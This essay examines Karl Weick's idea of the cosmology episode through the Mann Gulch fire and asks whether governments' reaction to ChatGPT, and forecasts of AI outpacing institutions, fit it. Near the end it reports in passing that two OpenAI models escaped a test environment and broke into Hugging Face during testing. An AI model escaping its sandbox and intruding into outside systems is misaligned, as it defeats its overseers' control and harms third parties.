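# Cosmology episodes and the disorientation caused by sudden AI advances

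## What a cosmology episode is and how to recognise one

A cosmology episode is a sudden, deep feeling that the world is no longer orderly, in which people lose both their understanding of events and their means of recovering it. Karl Weick (1936–2026), an organisational theorist at the University of Michigan, coined the term in 1985 and gave it its lasting definition in a 1993 study of a forest fire that killed thirteen men. Later researchers have applied it to hurricanes, terrorist attacks and changes of leadership in ordinary firms. Whether it also fits the bewilderment that followed sudden advances in AI, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, depends on how strictly one reads Weick's definition, which covers far less than shock in general.

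The term belongs to Weick's theory of sensemaking, the social process by which people build an account of what is happening that is plausible enough to act on, whether or not it is true. People act early in this process, and their actions change the situation they are trying to understand. Sally Maitlis of the University of Oxford, speaking to Daniel Butcher of the Academy of Management after Weick's death, gave the first weeks of Covid-19 as an example. Governments that classed the virus as flu-like or containable chose their measures accordingly, and those measures changed how the virus spread and how much of it officials could see.

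Such a class is part of a frame, a set of categories and assumptions people use to judge what kind of event they face. *Sensemaking Revisited* (Holt and Cornelissen, 2014) observes that people apply frames out of habit and seldom notice them until one fails. At the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, decision makers still thought of the site as "a factory that's stopped" while workers were dealing with leaking gas.

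Weick's first version of the idea, in his 1985 article "Cosmos vs. Chaos", was about people who know events only through electronic records. Events normally make sense within a set of assumptions, which Weick called a cosmos. A cosmology episode was the sudden loss of meaning that can follow when the record of an event is incomplete or cryptic. He thought that flaws in the data and people's limited capacity to process it make each other worse. An overloaded operator, for instance, will miss an error that makes the next reading harder to interpret.

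By 1993, Weick's definition no longer mentioned computers. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) borrowed the word "cosmology" from philosophy, where it means the study of the universe as a whole, and applied it to people's everyday assumptions that events cohere in time and space and that change unfolds in an orderly way. In a cosmology episode, people suddenly lose confidence in those assumptions, and the universe no longer seems "a rational, orderly system". Weick thought this was shattering because people's sense of what is happening and their means of rebuilding it "collapse together". He also described the experience informally as *vu jàdé*, the opposite of déjà vu: I have never been here before, I don't know where I am, and I don't know who can help me. Not knowing who can help matters because Weick thought of understanding as something people do with one another.

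### The Mann Gulch fire

Weick's case was a fire in Mann Gulch, a steep valley that runs down to the Missouri River in Montana. He took the facts from *Young Men and Fire* (1992), a posthumous book by Norman Maclean, an English professor and former Forest Service firefighter.

On 5 August 1949 the temperature was 97°F (36°C) and the fire danger rating was 74 out of 100. Sixteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, took off from Missoula at 2.30 in the afternoon. One fell ill in the turbulence and did not jump. The other fifteen landed at about 4.10, but their radio was smashed because its parachute failed to open. They met Jim Harrison, a ranger who had fought the fire alone for four hours, which brought their number back to sixteen. Like the spotters in the aircraft, the crew expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround and isolate by 10:00 the next morning.

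After eating, the crew set off along the south side of the gulch at about 5.10. Wagner Dodge, the foreman, had scouted ahead with Harrison and feared that the thick timber there might become a "death trap". He told his second in command, William Hellman, to take the men across to the north side and down towards the river while he and Harrison had a quick meal. Dodge caught up at 5.40 and went to the head of the line. Soon after, he saw that the fire had jumped the gulch and was burning 200 yards ahead, between the men and the water.

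Dodge turned the men round and led them at an angle up a slope of 76 percent, about 37 degrees, through dry grass two and a half feet tall. Flames 30 feet high followed at 610 feet a minute, roughly seven miles an hour, and gained on them. Dodge shouted to the men to drop their tools. Then he lit the grass in front of them with a match and ordered them to lie down in the burned patch, where the main fire would have no fuel. Nobody did. Someone, possibly Hellman, said "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here," and the men ran for the ridge.

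Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey escaped through a crevice in the rock at the top. Dodge survived by lying in the ashes of his own fire. The other thirteen died, two of them in hospital the next day. The heat melted the hands of Harrison's watch at 5.56.

### How roles and meaning fail together

Weick thought the speed of the fire only partly explained the deaths, and he focused his explanation on the crew's role structure, or who does what. In a smokejumper crew, the foreman sizes up the fire, sets the pace and looks for escape routes. The second in command walks at the back, repeats the orders and makes sure the men understand them. The rest clear a line around the fire.

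When Dodge sent Hellman to the front, he left no one at the back of the line to repeat orders. Hellman, now in the lead, had more practice carrying out plans than making them. The gaps between the men widened, and David Navon, who was taking photographs, tried to lead. The men's roles had therefore weakened before anyone was running.

Because their roles were weak, the men then lost their understanding of what was happening. They were strung out along a hillside in smoke and noise, with companions they hardly knew, and could not check their impressions with one another. They had to judge the fire by how others behaved. The foreman had stopped for supper and Navon was taking pictures, so the fire seemed unlikely to be serious, whatever the men saw for themselves.

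The crew's loss of understanding in turn weakened what was left of their roles. Only Dodge had seen the fire cross the gulch, so the others could see no reason for his order to turn away from the river. His order to drop their tools did more damage. Weick supposes that a firefighter told to throw away his tools must wonder what he now is, and that a crew that no longer feels like a crew has no foreman. By the time Dodge pointed to the burnt grass, he sounded to them like a man who had "gone nuts", although obeying him would have saved their lives.

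Weick describes this as a loop that amplifies any change. Less structure brings less meaning, and less meaning brings less structure, so a small loss of either grows with each turn. If one link were reversed, the loss would shrink instead. For example, if puzzled people respond by paying closer attention to one another, asking who is in charge and who has seen what, then less meaning brings *more* structure, which restores some meaning, and the disturbance dies away. Much of Weick's advice on resilience, including improvisation and respectful interaction, amounts to ways of reversing a link before it is too late.

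Attempts to find out what is happening can also start the trouble. Weick (1988) had already argued in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* that the actions people take to understand a crisis often intensify it. Mann Gulch fits that rather well, since Dodge handed the crew to Hellman after scouting the fire.

In Weick's account, the process ends in panic. William McDougall, a psychologist writing in 1920, held that panic breaks up a group. Sigmund Freud argued that the breakup comes first and causes the panic, because emotional ties make a danger seem small, and without them each person faces it alone and finds it much greater. Weick sided with Freud and pointed to the survivors. Sallee and Rumsey stayed together, and when Rumsey collapsed half hysterical into a juniper bush, Sallee stood over him in silence until he got up. Dodge kept acting as though he had a crew to save.

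This is weak evidence for a causal claim. There were only three survivors, and one of them, Dodge, survived alone in a spot the others had refused. Eldon Diettert ran up the hill close to Sallee and Rumsey but did not turn back to the crevice, and he died. The terrain may have affected who survived as much as companionship did.

### Four tests

Weick never turned his definition into a checklist. Four tests follow from its wording and from the use he made of the fire.

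1. The change is sudden. Sixteen minutes separated Dodge's return to the head of the line from the time on Harrison's watch. Weakness may build up unnoticed for much longer, as it did that afternoon, but the collapse itself comes faster than people can adjust to it.
2. The old account of events fails. People's categories no longer fit what they see, and they feel the misfit. A person who holds a wrong category in comfort is making a mistake, perhaps a fatal one, but is not in a cosmology episode. When debris struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA used the label "in-family", its term for a problem it had met and analysed before. The label was wrong, and it kept the event inside the old account.
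3. The means of building a new account fail too. People cannot gather reports or compare them, cannot find anyone whose judgement they trust, and do not recognise an answer when someone offers one. Sallee said later that he had not been sure what Dodge's fire was for. He understood it when he looked back from the ridge.
4. Roles and orders stop working. Posts stand empty, instructions reach no one or make no sense, and people who would normally act together act separately.

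The definition of a cosmology episode centres on people losing both their understanding of what is happening and the means to restore it. Weick explains this loss partly by the failure of roles. Role failure is also practical to use as evidence, because outsiders can observe whether people carry out orders but have to infer what they felt.

### Surprise without collapse

Many shocks pass only the first two tests. A distinction that the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir drew in 1983 helps to separate them from the rest. He was writing about the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and caught its intelligence service unprepared. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) explains that Lanir used "situational surprise" for an adversary's unexpected act that still fits the victim's existing ideas, such as an attack that comes in autumn when the general staff expected it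 in spring. A fundamental surprise refutes the ideas themselves. In 1973, Israelis learned that they had been wrong about their own military and social strength. According to *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown* (Bar, 2025), analysts had considered a situational surprise beforehand and judged it improbable, while the possibility of a fundamental surprise had never occurred to them.

A fundamental surprise therefore destroys the old account, but not necessarily the means of making a new one. Weick mentions Lanir's work among several ideas close to his own, but complains that they all describe how improbable the event was and neglect the person it happens to, especially that person's inability to rebuild some sense of it.

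The war shows how much the two conditions can differ. Neither Lanir nor Weick applied the four tests to it, but doing so gives a mixed result. Israel's picture of itself broke within days, yet its commanders kept issuing orders that soldiers carried out, and its forces crossed the Suez Canal before the fighting ended. In November the government appointed the Agranat Commission to find out what had gone wrong, which suggests the country still had the means to build a new account. The tests could give a different result for individual soldiers in the overrun positions, who may have had a much worse time.

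This is why the third test matters most. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, a case study of a catastrophic computer failure in a healthcare organisation, argues that people cannot monitor or anticipate an event they cannot conceive of, so they can only respond to it and learn from it. If they keep those two abilities, a fundamental surprise can even benefit them by teaching them to imagine a wider range of events. If they lose both, they are in a cosmology episode like the one Weick described among the men at Mann Gulch.

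People who can still inquire need time and better information, but more information does little for people who cannot, because they have no way to use it. Dodge's crew could see the escape fire that might have saved them, and they did not use it. In *Leadership When Events Don't Play By the Rules*, Weick quotes a remark by the sociologist Erving Goffman that describes this difference: "We tolerate the unexplained but not the inexplicable".

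### Does the case support the idea?

All this rests heavily on one fire and one book about it. Weick did no fieldwork in Mann Gulch. He read Maclean's book, gave a lecture on the subject in April 1993 and published the article that December. He defended Maclean's evidence, which came from interviews, official records, physical traces on the hillside and mathematical models of fire. By his count, this combination guarded against twelve of fifteen recognised sources of error.

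The defence works better for the fire's movements than for the crew's state of mind. Dodge had died five years after the disaster, so Maclean had two living witnesses, whom he took back to the gulch in 1978. When he compared their memories with the physical evidence, the memories were less accurate about the minutes before the men reached safety than about the time after. The theory depends on those earlier minutes. Weick wrote only that the men "may have felt" the onset of *vu jàdé*.

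Thomas Basbøll, who coaches academics in writing and has checked Weick's article against Maclean's book, accuses Weick of getting the story wrong. Weick blamed the crew's "stubborn belief" that it faced a 10:00 fire. In *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), Basbøll replies that smokejumpers called every fire a ten o'clock fire, and that control by 10:00 in the morning had been Forest Service policy since the 1930s. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of how the men judged this particular fire. Maclean also reports that after about an hour on the ground they gave up hope of finishing by morning. Basbøll could find no passage in which they ignored warning signs, and the hillside hid the fire from them when it turned deadly.

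The best reply is that the men could revise their timetable and still keep the same frame. They accepted a longer job but still thought of it as a job, and walked on with their tools towards a fire they meant to fight from the side. The spotters had also made an actual estimate for this fire, regardless of what "10:00 fire" meant as slang. Even so, Basbøll has the stronger argument about stubbornness. Weick's own list of the crew's experiences begins with men growing uneasy because the fire does not behave as a 10:00 fire should, which hardly suggests that they refused to see what was happening. Weick's points about the split crew, the missing link at the back of the line, and the order that nobody understood survive this criticism because they never depended on a stubborn belief.

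Basbøll also argues, in *Error and Blame, part 3* (2015), that Weick's method leads him to find faults on the hillside and overlook the officials whose policy put the men there. Any study of disoriented people runs this risk. A group may become disoriented because someone with more power gave it an impossible task, and an account of the group's confusion won't reveal that.

Firefighters took the analysis seriously. The Forest Service reprinted *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* with the findings of a workshop on human factors in wildland firefighting. In *South Canyon Revisited*, a talk for the same workshop, Weick applied parts of the analysis to a Colorado fire that killed fourteen people in July 1994. This second case counters the charge that the idea fits only one event, but it doesn't resolve Basbøll's objection, since an analysis can be useful to practitioners and still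 misreport what happened in 1949.

Holt and Cornelissen suspect that scholars now interpret every breakdown through the Mann Gulch story. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that shock and dislocation are also ways of becoming aware of the world, and that new meanings can begin there. If they are right, a person who reports feeling lost may already be learning, so we can't tell from the feeling alone whether their means of understanding have failed.

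The claim that the men panicked is the weakest part of Weick's account. According to Basbøll, Maclean said that the men did not panic and that Dodge led them admirably. This fits sociological research on disasters. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, studied how people behave in emergencies for half a century and concluded that panic is rare and mutual help common. Later researchers found the same even where panic might be expected. Norris Johnson and Drue Johnston studied the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people, and found that employees extended their ordinary jobs to meet the emergency and helped guests get out. Survivors of the London bombings of July 2005 told John Drury and colleagues that strangers had looked after one another in the dark.

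A defender of Weick can reply that Quarantelli never called panic impossible. In 1954 he defined it as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight that is neither social nor rational, and he expected it where people feel trapped, powerless and alone. Mann Gulch came close to that description, but the men's flight was not obviously irrational. One of the Forest Service's four guidelines for such emergencies was to get to the top of a ridge, where the fuel is thinner, and the two men who got there unburned survived. Some concern for others also remained. On his way up, Rumsey took a shovel that Diettert was still carrying and leaned it against a pine tree.

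It is safer to leave panic out of the idea of a cosmology episode, and none of the four tests requires it. A group can lose its shared understanding and its working roles while every member acts sensibly on what they can see. The research on disasters suggests that people in danger usually respond to confusion by drawing closer and sharing out the work, so one should expect the damping version of Weick's loop to be the norm and runaway collapse the exception. Anyone who diagnoses a cosmology episode has to show from what people did that their inquiries and roles broke down, and cannot infer this from how frightened or astonished they were.

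## Whether the reaction to ChatGPT was a cosmology episode

### From a crew to a government

Weick called the crew at Mann Gulch a "minimal organization" and thought such groups especially prone to sudden losses of meaning. A government has far more structure, including written laws, archives, deputies who take over when a minister resigns, and several bodies that examine the same event separately. Any of these could stop the loss of roles and the loss of meaning from worsening each other, so collapse should be rarer in a government than in a crew.

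Scholars have nevertheless applied the idea to whole nations. *Cosmology episodes* (2016), by James Douglas Orton and Kari O'Grady, reviews 164 citations of the phrase. They sorted the citations by level (individual, team, organisation, community and nation) and by five processes of resilience: anticipating, losing sense, improvising, remaking sense and renewing. They also distinguished five types of episode by intensity: catastrophe, disaster, crisis, ancillary and metaphorical. On this scale, the Red River floods of 1997 count as a disaster, and the introduction of new technology in an Italian courtroom counts as a metaphorical episode.

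If the courtroom counts as a cosmology episode, so does the reaction to ChatGPT, but then the term is not very informative. Court staff who struggle with new equipment can ask someone how it works, and the judge still presides. The five processes broaden the term further, because only the loss of sense matches Weick's definition, and an organisation that copes well with an ordinary upset could show the other four.

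Drawing conclusions about a group or institution from one person's experience causes a different problem. In *Resilience Processes during Cosmology Episodes* (2016), O'Grady and Orton studied the Haiti earthquake of January 2010 through one grandmother, whom they treated as a "microcosmic representation" of the Haitian people. Her story may be good evidence of how Haitians lived through the disaster, but it can't show whether the ministries could still issue orders. Similarly, a scientist's distress about AI is poor evidence about the condition of a government.

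For an institution, then, the four tests have to be based on what it does, and "sudden" has to cover a longer period, because a year is a short time for a parliament that takes several years to pass a law.

### November 2022 to November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did so.

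On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, on the grounds that the company had no clear legal basis for collecting it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service on 28 April.

In a one-sentence statement released on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

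The European Union was already writing its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated systems mainly by their intended purpose, but a model that people can use for almost anything has no single purpose. The member states had noticed this gap, and the text they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, included provisions on general-purpose AI. The European Parliament added duties for the makers of "foundation models" in June 2023. Negotiators did not settle the rules for general-purpose models until December 2023.

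By then the United Kingdom had held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration there on the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

### Hofstadter and the forecasters

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, came close to describing the feeling Weick meant. In a podcast interview posted in June 2023, he said it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". When he began studying the mind around 1960, one typing error could ruin a program, and he had assumed that machines were hundreds of years away from anything like human thought. By the time of the interview, he expected them to eclipse people, perhaps in five years, perhaps in twenty. He thought about it every day, and it depressed him.

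In the same interview, Hofstadter described a more gradual loss of confidence. He said that certain systems had started to give him pause "maybe 20 years ago", and he listed chess, Go, translation and even poetry as goals that AI had since reached. The change looked abrupt to his readers, but he had voiced such fears in private since at least 2014, while criticising language models in public.

He had also begun to build a new account. He was astonished that something like deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he concluded that he had been naive and that the human mind might be less mysterious than he had supposed. He was learning from a fundamental surprise, however miserable it felt. He said he saw no way of going back, but that is despair about where events are heading, which requires a fairly definite view of them.

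Surveys of AI researchers as a group give a calmer picture. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran one a few months before ChatGPT's release and another in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the later survey, which 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading venues answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that was 15 percent of those it contacted, and the 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two of the same venues.

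The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents matched probabilities to years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50 percent probability in 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061.

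The 13-year jump looks less like a breakdown in respondents' understanding of AI when compared with other answers in the survey. For the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds, the expected date moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than the eventful year did. Respondents who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116, though the two mean nearly the same thing. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that such results depend on how analysts fit and combine the curves.

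The shift was probably real even so, because AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions both times, and even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. But Lanir's distinction suggests it was a situational surprise. Researchers had already expected machines to overtake people at some point, and after 2022 they expected it sooner. They also seem to have thought they still held similar views of the future. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, and only 10 percent answered "a lot".

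AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), used a different panel and an easier target, AI that beats most skilled professionals at nearly all their non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median among the panel's superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 2047. Experts and superforecasters also rated AI's likely impact on a ten-level scale, as they had nine months earlier, and 74 percent of the 264 who answered both times stayed within one level of their first forecast.

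Steady forecasts can still be wrong in the same direction year after year, which is a serious fault. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. Stephanie Chan, an AI company employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to slow automated AI development, described being surprised "again and again" despite constant updating. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called a recent acceleration "very unexpected" and then measured it as five months ahead of an already published scenario. But people who track their errors, and can say by how many months they were wrong, still have the means to correct them.

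### Parliaments and ministries

Nobody has applied Weick's tests to how governments reacted to ChatGPT, so the evidence has to come from research done for other purposes. In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) used automated text analysis and qualitative reading to study transcripts of debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, driven mostly by concerns about ethics and regulation.

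That is good evidence of a policy shock, a sudden rise in official attention after an event that policymakers did not expect. The topics legislators discussed varied by country. Americans stressed defence, while Singaporeans linked AI to economic innovation and the workforce. Members of the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance, and the Swiss said rather little, mostly about regulation. Each legislature could say what kind of issue AI was, and the differences between them don't necessarily suggest a group breaking apart, because they had never been one group.

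Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the narratives in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024. Their findings appear in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by CAIS, a German research institute unrelated to the Center for AI Safety. The documents cast certain actors as heroes or beneficiaries, presented AI as something that good policy could govern effectively, and called for coordinated regulation. ChatGPT changed these narratives very little. This is compatible with the surge that Suter and colleagues measured, since members can discuss AI much more often without changing how they describe it.

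The story was available to reuse because EU officials had worked on it for years. *Narrative dynamics in European Commission AI policy* (af Malmborg, 2023) follows the Commission from its first communication on AI to its legislative proposal, and treats the whole process as sensemaking under uncertainty.

The Parliament's story about governable AI may instead have stayed stable because nobody asked whether it still held, much as NASA kept its label for the Columbia debris. That would be a mistake but not a cosmology episode. Formal documents are also where confusion is least likely to show, because members and their staff negotiate the wording before publication.

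Britain is the more likely example of a government whose understanding of AI broke down. In March 2023 its government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and promised no new law for the time being. By November it was hosting a summit on catastrophic risk and setting up a public body for AI safety. Cheung (2025) analysed the ideas behind this change in *Generative AI, generating crisis* and concluded that a perceived crisis, framed as a threat to humanity, had led the government to change its approach.

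So one frame replaced another within about eight months, and that speed counts against a collapse of sensemaking. Unlike Dodge's men, British ministers accepted the new account they were offered, whether or not that was a good choice. They found money and staff for it and persuaded other governments to come and discuss it.

### Other explanations

If governments did not lose their bearings, something else must explain the alarm, the burst of activity and the thin results. *Future Shock* (Leslie and Perini, 2024) takes its title from Alvin Toffler's 1970 book. Queen Mary University of London, which hosted a discussion of the idea, described future shock as a society's struggle to adapt to the pace of change. Leslie and Perini point out that people in industry, universities, government and civil society were preparing AI standards and policies well before 2022. In their view, a crisis came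 anyway because public concern about the hasty spread of generative AI grew while effective regulation was lacking.

On this account, people broadly knew what worried them but lacked the power or time to deal with it, which is nearly the reverse of what happened at Mann Gulch.

Political scientists have another explanation, called the policy window. John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments act when a visible problem, a favourable political mood and an available proposal come together, and that advocates keep proposals ready for such moments. The European evidence fits this well. A draft law already existed, the member states had written provisions for general-purpose AI, and the Parliament did not need to change its narrative. ChatGPT supplied the visible problem. The explanation fits Britain less well, because its government had just published a different plan.

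A more suspicious reading is that interested parties encouraged and shaped the sense of crisis. Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix?*, examined the first international initiatives on generative AI: the G7's Hiroshima process, reports by the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Bletchley summit. She found that a few developed countries dominated these initiatives, which focused mostly on managing risk, largely neglected the purpose of the technology and gave the public little part in decisions. She calls this narrow, technocratic approach a "governance fix".

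In *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues contrast the officials' talk of a turning point for humanity with what followed, mainly voluntary commitments and non-binding codes. They ask who controls the agenda for frontier AI. Cheung likewise treats the power to set the agenda as a force in its own right.

None of this proves that anyone deliberately created the alarm. Company heads signed the extinction statement, and companies may gain when officials discuss distant catastrophes instead of market power. But the signatories also included academics with no product to sell, and people can sincerely believe something that benefits them. The claim that the framing served some interests better than others is well supported, but showing that interested parties planned it would require evidence of intent, such as internal documents or records of lobbying.

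The public debate never lacked frames for understanding generative AI. *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (University of Stuttgart, 2024) discusses an article by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues that identified four competing narratives. One warned of systems beyond human control, another called for faster development on the grounds that the benefits outweighed the risks, a third focused on present harms such as deepfakes, and the fourth tried to address immediate and existential risks together. Too many accounts can be as bewildering as too few, and an official who heard all four in one week might well have felt lost. Still, each narrative had advocates who could explain it and say what they wanted done.

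### A verdict on each test

The change was sudden for the public and for legislatures but less so for specialists, in large part because they noticed it at different times. Hofstadter had been uneasy for twenty years, and EU member states were drafting clauses on general-purpose AI before most voters had heard of it.

The test of whether the old account failed gives a mixed result. The account failed for Hofstadter, by his own description, and for Britain, which replaced its frame within the year. It failed in part for the EU, which sorted systems by purpose and needed an extra category. The European Parliament kept its existing account. Italy's regulator used its existing categories, treating ChatGPT as a service that handled personal data and was therefore already covered by the law on personal data.

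Officials still had the means to build a new account of events, although there is a fair case that they did not. In 2023 eminent scientists contradicted one another in public, so it was hard for officials to know whose advice to trust. The companies that governments hoped to regulate also held much of the relevant knowledge. Cheung (2024) notes in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* that the advances surprised even some experts. Despite these handicaps, officials held hearings, amended drafts, hired specialists and compared notes with other governments, all within twelve months. Their inquiries were strained and possibly skewed towards the people with the best access, but they continued.

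Roles and orders kept working too. The clearest example is Italy, where a regulator gave an order, a foreign company obeyed it within days, and the two then negotiated the terms of its return. The laboratories' refusal to pause differs from the moment when Dodge's men ran past his fire, because Dodge was their foreman and the people who signed the open letter had no authority over the laboratories. The weak agreements that Leslie and colleagues criticise are harder to judge, since a government that signs a voluntary code may be unable or unwilling to do more, but in either case it is still acting as a government.

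On a strict reading, the reaction to ChatGPT was a fundamental surprise for some individuals and a policy shock for governments, but the evidence does not support calling it a cosmology episode. That evidence is biased, because speeches, surveys and official papers come from people who can already describe what is happening. Officials in a ministry could have spent two weeks in the spring of 2023 unsure who should handle the problem, and no transcript would show it. The record is therefore strong evidence against a lasting collapse of sensemaking but much weaker evidence against brief ones, which only diaries, internal messages or interviews with the officials could reveal.

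## How to judge the claim that AI will outrun institutions

Governments that understood what was happening in 2023 could still become disoriented if AI advances much faster than it did then. People who warn that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, will outrun institutions usually mean one of three things. Laws may take effect years after the technology they cover appears. The categories in the rules may stop fitting, as when a law sorts AI systems by purpose and a system appears that has no single purpose. Or institutions may lose the ability to form new categories at all, as the crew at Mann Gulch did, and only this third problem is a cosmology episode.

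An institution can be late or use outdated categories without collapsing, though writers often present evidence of either problem as evidence of collapse. A law can come five years late even if its drafters understood the problem throughout, and a committee that replaces an obsolete category can still form new ones. But one problem can lead to another. An institution that stays late long enough will end up using old categories, and one whose categories fail too often may run out of people with time to replace them.

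### The case for a century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the strongest case that institutions will fall behind. It starts by comparing growth rates. Human research effort grows by at most 4 percent a year. Meanwhile, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. If both trends continue, they will together multiply the amount of AI work of the same standard by 25 every year.

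Suppose that AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers, say 100 units each. If human effort then grew by 4 percent in a year and AI effort grew 25-fold, people would contribute 104 units and AI 2,500, about thirteen times the original total. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect electricity supply and other limits to slow the growth of computing power within a decade, but they still estimate average growth of more than tenfold a year. They also see a roughly even chance that AI would speed up the improvement of its own software, which would raise that figure. They conclude that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

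People would not speed up along with technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the changes of the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade, in which the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

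Official timetables can be just as rigid. In 2020 a US Food and Drug Administration committee met to discuss Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

Most of this argument is that institutions would act too late. Some of it concerns categories, since lawmakers would have to decide what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space. It comes closest to describing a collapse of sensemaking where MacAskill and Moorhouse say that institutions would have no time for slow trial and error, which is how they usually learn. An institution that must make its next decision before it can see the results of the last one has lost part of its means of sensemaking. But a cabinet with 20 minutes to decide may decide badly and still keep its roles and channels of reporting. A cosmology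 episode would require hurry to break those up too, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't try to show that it would.

### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, developing it into products, people choosing to use those products, and diffusion, which requires organisations to change how they work and sometimes requires changes in the law. Faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity. The gains came when owners rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

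Feedback from the real world also takes time. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on public roads.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that a company can release a product to millions of people in a day without changing what most of them do. Almost a year after "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were added to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

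*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis in the newsletter Second Thoughts, reduces the essay's case to two claims. The first is that there is no quick route to AI so general and capable that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The other is that people will choose to keep humans in charge and maintain other safety measures even when dropping them would be tempting. This second claim makes the argument slightly circular when applied to institutions. Slow diffusion gives regulators, courts and professional bodies time to adapt, but diffusion is slow partly because those bodies already work, so some of the delay would disappear if they stopped working.

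Narayanan and Kapoor also do not think that slow change is easy to foresee. They point out that the harm flattering chatbots did to some people surprised most observers, and that such surprises make AI a more serious challenge for policymakers.

### Which premises 2026 has supported

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for MacAskill and Moorhouse's premise about capabilities. They had predicted that progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can work by reasoning alone, and slower in fields that require expensive experiments. According to Todd, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

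The economy, however, has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, even though AI companies' revenue had grown faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises now looks weaker. They hold that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene after a model is built. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That harm occurred during testing, before slow adoption could protect anyone.

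The claim depends on AI being able to take over research as a whole, which is still unsettled. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that AI improves quickly on tasks with answers that are easy to check. But in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. The 25-fold growth rate changes the world only if AI can do most kinds of research, including the kinds that nobody can check automatically. Results like these can go out of date within months, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly.

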